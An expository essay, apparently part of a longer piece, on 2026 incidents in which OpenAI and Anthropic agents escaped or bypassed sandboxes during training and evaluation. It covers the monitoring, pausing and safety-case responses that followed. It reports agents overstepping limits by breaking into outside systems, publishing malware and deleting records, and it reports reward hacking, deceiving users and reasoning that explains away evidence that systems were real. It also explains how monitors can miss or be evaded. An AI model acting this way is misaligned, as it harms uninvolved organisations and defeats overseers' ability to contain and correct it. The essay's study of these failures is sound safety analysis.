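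Finally, the best policy may involve something no mentor would try, like route C. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to solve this. They say that among agents for general computable environments, the only ones with stronger guarantees than Mentee are those that their theorem shows will be destroyed or incapacitated. They leave open whether some standard lies in between. They compare the problem to raising children. Parents let their children explore but try to keep irreversible dangers out of their surroundings, so that a child may break an arm but not a neck.

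## Training runs and tests of 2026 that reached real systems

Developers usually keep agents built on language models away from irreversible dangers by running them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. If an agent deletes the wrong files there, its developer starts a fresh copy and nobody outside notices. As long as the sandbox isolates the agent, losses during exploration are harmless and resets are easy, so the first two assumptions behind a separate exploration phase are true. In 2026, agents made by the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic reached other organisations' systems, either because they got out of a sandbox or because someone had set it up wrongly.

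The developers were running these agents either to train them or to evaluate them. In training, the score for each attempt is used to change the model, whereas an evaluation leaves the model unchanged and uses the score only to measure what the model can do. Most of the well-documented incidents happened in evaluations.

### An agent in training reaches the internet

The training incident happened at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that an agent in a reinforcement-learning run got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The run was meant to train a research model, not to do work for anyone. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed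 it on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

Most of the known harm was to OpenAI, which lost time and had to make repairs. The chatbot's operator received queries from an agent that should never have been online, but no damage is known. The first assumption therefore failed only slightly, partly by luck, since the agent might have contacted a more fragile system. The second failed because restarting a sandbox can't undo a message already sent from it. The incident didn't test the third assumption, about later use of the final policy, because the model was still in training.

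OpenAI had recently tried to prevent this. Its statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, describes a two-week pause in training to harden its research environments and test them by simulated attack. During the September pause, the company again had teams of agents try to break out, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that monitors detect only once the agent is out.

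According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses on 22 October that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

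### Evaluations that reached other organisations

In a larger incident in July, agents that should have stayed isolated had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was measuring their ability to carry out cyberattacks. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The first assumption failed outright, because Hugging Face was harmed by a test it had no part in. The second failed too, because OpenAI could restart its evaluation but could not undo the break-in.

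OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. It reported three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents describes what followed:

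- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into accounts at unrelated organisations, and stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

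Here too, outsiders were harmed, and starting a fresh sandbox could not restore their records or their privacy. The developer also didn't know at first that anyone had been harmed. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a letter to Anthropic that an incident in April went undetected for roughly three months. The incident involving Opus 4.6 happened in January, and Anthropic identified it only in August. Safety Gym's simulator counted every unsafe step automatically, but in these evaluations someone had to search a very large number of records to find the harm.

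The incidents also bear on the third assumption, because Anthropic was using evaluations to predict how its models would behave after release. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. When Anthropic later built a simulated exercise like this, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Yet the first three incidents involved only six runs, found in a scan of about 141,000 records. The behaviour was probably rare because models seldom faced this situation, and a test that leaves out a situation can't measure how the final policy behaves in it.

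Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was simulated. It then edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and restarted the model from various points in the record. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now also sees two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which they read the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness in pursuing a narrow task.

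A model that can tell an exercise from real work could in principle behave freely in one and carefully in the other. Claude was told that it had no internet access, which worked like the phase marker in Murphy and Saenz's clinical model, but the statement was false. Anthropic now asks its partners to instruct the model not to use the internet instead, which still applies if the configuration is wrong.

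### Pausing, monitoring and blocking

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring OpenAI introduced in the same period. Automated classifiers examine a model's activity as it produces each token, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

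OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. So an agent could have up to an hour to act, which may be acceptable in a sealed sandbox but is a long time on somebody else's system.

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For evaluations, it then introduced a classifier that blocks a suspected escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. By the end of August, most training had resumed with a similar classifier, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or a better version of the classifier.

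Blocking an action during training, unlike blocking it after release, can teach the model to evade the monitor. If caught attempts score badly and undetected ones score well, the algorithm reinforces whatever the monitor misses. Anthropic says it modified the training classifier to avoid rewarding evasion. To avoid a related problem, OpenAI's guidelines keep the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there.

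### What a safety case for training has to show

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as part of development.

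OpenAI's rules have usually concentrated on deployment. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards before the release of a model that reaches "High" capability. It requires safeguards during development only for models that reach the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release them. In August, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, covers models in external use and only some cases of internal use.

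On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI describes that as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They ask for evidence about three things:

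1. Training should not reward cheating, so people and automated agents check the tasks and the graders.
2. The sandbox and the systems around it should contain the model, so developers repeatedly attack them using versions of the model from the run itself.
3. Live monitoring should catch misbehaviour, and the run should stop automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague also has to look for holes in the argument and write a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders in research and safety, each of whom can veto the run. If a serious incident happens anyway, the guidelines call for investigating its causes in training, promptly notifying affected outsiders and publishing the findings.

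A safety case for release can rely on tests of the finished model, but a safety case for training has to cover later versions that nobody has tested, because the model changes with every update. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developers intend) is less certain, and more on alignment and system-level controls as access widens. A safety case for training must therefore show that containment would hold even if the model behaved badly, and that the developers can stop the run and return to an earlier version.

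The number of attempts makes this hard to prove. Suppose that a run includes a million attempts, each with the same small chance $p$ of an escape. The chance that none escapes is

$$(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000}$$

For this to be at least 95%, $p$ must be below about one in 20 million. Showing that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take nearly 60 million attempts without an escape. Two layers of protection make the target easier to reach. If the sandbox and the monitor fail independently, and the monitor always acts in time, they can each fail about once in 4,400 attempts and still meet the target.

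But the layers may not fail independently. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Based on that reasoning, the monitor wrongly classified the environment as simulated, so the error the model used to justify the attack would also have kept the monitor from flagging it. In Anthropic's tests, the newer monitors that directly block actions reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A good safety case would have to include a search for such shared weaknesses as well as a list of safeguards.

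### Whether bad habits carry over

The model itself can also carry behavior from one phase into the next. A reward based only on the final result reinforces cheating that the grader doesn't notice. Such cheating is called reward hacking, and the final policy keeps the habit if it spreads beyond the tasks where it arose.

Anthropic saw a mild case in February 2026, while training Mythos Preview. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, and the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. It also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model had learned these habits, losing three days of training, and corrected the tasks. Developers can restore an earlier version of a model even when they can't undo its effects on the world, but they have to notice the problem first. Anthropic did not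 detect a tendency to hack rewards in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training.

For a stronger test, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its own training environments that were open to cheating. Models had already cheated in some of them during real runs, and reviewers had found the flaws in others. Anthropic then put the trained model into simulated scenarios, partly based on that summer's incidents, in which another language model made up the results of its actions. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. In the cyber scenarios, it behaved worse than the same model before this training and worse than several publicly available models.

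The comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to much more serious misconduct. It is weaker evidence of how much an ordinary training run contributes, because all 80 environments allowed cheating. When Anthropic froze changes to its normal training environments for about a month in April, it flagged over 10% of them, and some of those were only broken or misconfigured. The evidence is also limited because the scenarios were simulated and the developer ran the study itself.

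Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to the Mythos 5 incidents, but it found no single cause for the model's biased reasoning. This reasoning appeared in some training attempts but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage it. Adding more tasks designed to teach good conduct reduced it. The model's recklessness in pursuit of a score, by contrast, resembles what the 80 environments produced, so the two faults may have different origins.

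Habits a model learns during training can carry over into its final policy, so even a developer who cares only about that policy has a reason to watch how the model earns its rewards. Testing the final model would be enough only if the tests caught every such habit, and Anthropic's pre-release audits had missed faults that later proved serious.

### Provoking bad behaviour on purpose

A separate testing phase still has a clear advantage, because developers can see whether a model misbehaves before it has access to anything valuable. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include an exercise with a deliberate configuration mistake and no permitted solution. In Anthropic's simulated copies of the incidents, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs. That rate is still high, but Anthropic now knows about it and can train against it.

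Testing also led OpenAI to cancel the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Astra was not one of the models in that month's pause. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor and had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that some employees used internally. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before letting some employees use it again. The company takes this as support for releasing models in stages and learning from each stage.

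David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left, argues that developers won't be able to keep fixing problems as they appear once AI agents act autonomously, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants redundant protection like that in nuclear plants and busy airports, so that one human error can't cause a disaster. The Claude incidents support his case for redundancy, since Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

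Even with better containment, a test in an obvious simulation also doesn't show what a model will do elsewhere. In every simulated run where the two newer Claude models did harm, they first stated that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the 30% may overstate how often they would attack a real system. But Mythos 5 also said its environment was simulated while it was attacking real systems. A test realistic enough to show what a model will do outside a simulation is harder to build.

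### Who may bear the remaining risk

The owners of outside systems never agreed to take part in these runs and tests, unlike most participants in clinical trials. thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who argues that reinforcement learning should go ahead only with a guarantee that it will not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. On this view, any difficulty in giving that guarantee is the developer's problem.

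thezvi would accept some expected damage, provided that it is well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI does pay. This amounts to giving losses during training their full weight and sending the bill to the party that gains from them. It doesn't work for damage without a known upper limit, and for an agent that might reach the open internet, the limit is difficult to know. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until it has guardrails approved by a third party.

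By November, OpenAI had made containment stricter. *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. Training offline protects the first two assumptions but somewhat weakens the third, because an agent that has practised only with stored or simulated websites may later work on the live web, where pages change and other people respond.

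OpenAI also signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, who will examine models during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months to investigate, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence.

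These arrangements bind only the company that adopts them, and a developer that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since suggested common rules that would require every developer to show adequate safeguards at each new level of capability before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not yet specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.
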